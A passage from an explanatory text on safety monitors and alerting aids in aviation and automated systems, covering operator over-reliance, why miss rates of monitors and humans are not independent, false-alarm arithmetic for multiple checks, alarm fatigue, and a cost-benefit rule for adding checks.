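Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Whether that improvement makes up for the events the aid misses depends on what those events are. The experiment counted every event equally, but in an aircraft a single event that the aid fails to announce may cause a crash.

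The result matters for any safety argument that relies on people as a backup. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of unsafe states and operators without a monitor miss 3%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 0.3% of unsafe states will get past both. But if operators who have a monitor miss 41% of what it fails to flag, the figure is 4.1%, almost 14 times as high. Students in a laboratory are a poor guide to the exact rate for trained crews, but multiplying the rates is still unsafe because, as with the simulated cars, the misses are not independent.

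The students thought the aid announced only 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so too much trust in the aid does not easily explain their behavior. Alberdi (2009), reviewing research on alerting systems, argues that the term "over-reliance" can mislead employers into responding with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. An operator may have learned to look at the gauges when the aid gives an alert, and so look less often when it is silent.

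### The price of more checks

Each check leaves gaps, but adding more checks can reduce them. In EASA's audit of take-off errors, adding position and acceleration checks to a parameter check raised the share of detectable errors from 30% to 89%.

Each check also adds false alarms. If 20 independent checks each give a false alarm in 0.5% of safe cases, the chance that at least one sounds in a safe case is:

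1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 9.5%

If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, this set of checks raises about 95 false alarms for every unsafe action it catches, even if it catches them all. To keep the combined false-alarm rate near 1%, each check's rate would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.05%. The combined rate would be lower if the checks tended to raise false alarms on the same actions.

Requiring two checks to agree before an alarm sounds would cut false alarms to about 0.45% of safe cases. But it would defeat the purpose of having many checks, because a single wrong condition, such as retracted flaps, may trigger only one of them.

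How often a check runs also matters, because even a low false-alarm rate produces frequent false alarms when the check runs many times a second. Terrosi and colleagues report false-alarm rates between 0.4% and 1% in a simulation that ran at ten steps a second. If each step counts as one case, the monitor gave a false alert every 10 to 25 seconds on average, which would make a car that braked each time unusable on a real road.

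People and companies sometimes respond to unreliable alarms by disabling them. Airlines disabled early weight and balance systems, and Amazon's engineers disabled the automatic removal of servers during the 2025 outage. People may also stop paying attention, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the hot pipe below the relief valve. These cases do not show how many false alarms people will tolerate.

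False alarms can also do harm when people believe them. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulator experiment in which a cockpit display showed a false message about an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, but virtually all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

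A simple model with invented percentages shows how extra checks can reduce safety. Suppose a few checks detect 60% of unsafe states and the crew act on 95% of alarms, so they deal with 57% of unsafe states. More checks raise detection to 90%, but after many false alarms the crew act on only 60% of alarms, so they deal with 54% of unsafe states. The result depends on how far the response rate falls, which a designer would have to measure with real crews.

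*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes reporting three separate figures for a monitor: the safety it adds, the hazard that remains, and the availability it costs. To decide whether to add a check, a designer has to compare them. Let π be the probability of an unsafe state, Δ the coverage that the check adds, and *f* the false alarms it adds per safe case. If a missed danger costs *H* and a false alarm costs *K*, the check is worth adding when:

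πΔ*H* > (1 − π)*fK*

If one state in 1,000 is unsafe, a check that adds 5 percentage points of coverage and 0.5% false alarms is worthwhile if a missed danger is at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The harm of a false alarm has to include any loss of attention to other alarms.

*K* also depends on when the alarm comes. A false alarm from the Boeing temperature comparison delays the crew by a minute or two at the start of taxiing, while one from an acceleration monitor makes them abandon the take-off. A designer can therefore accept a higher false-alarm rate from checks that run early and reserve alarms during the take-off roll for large discrepancies.
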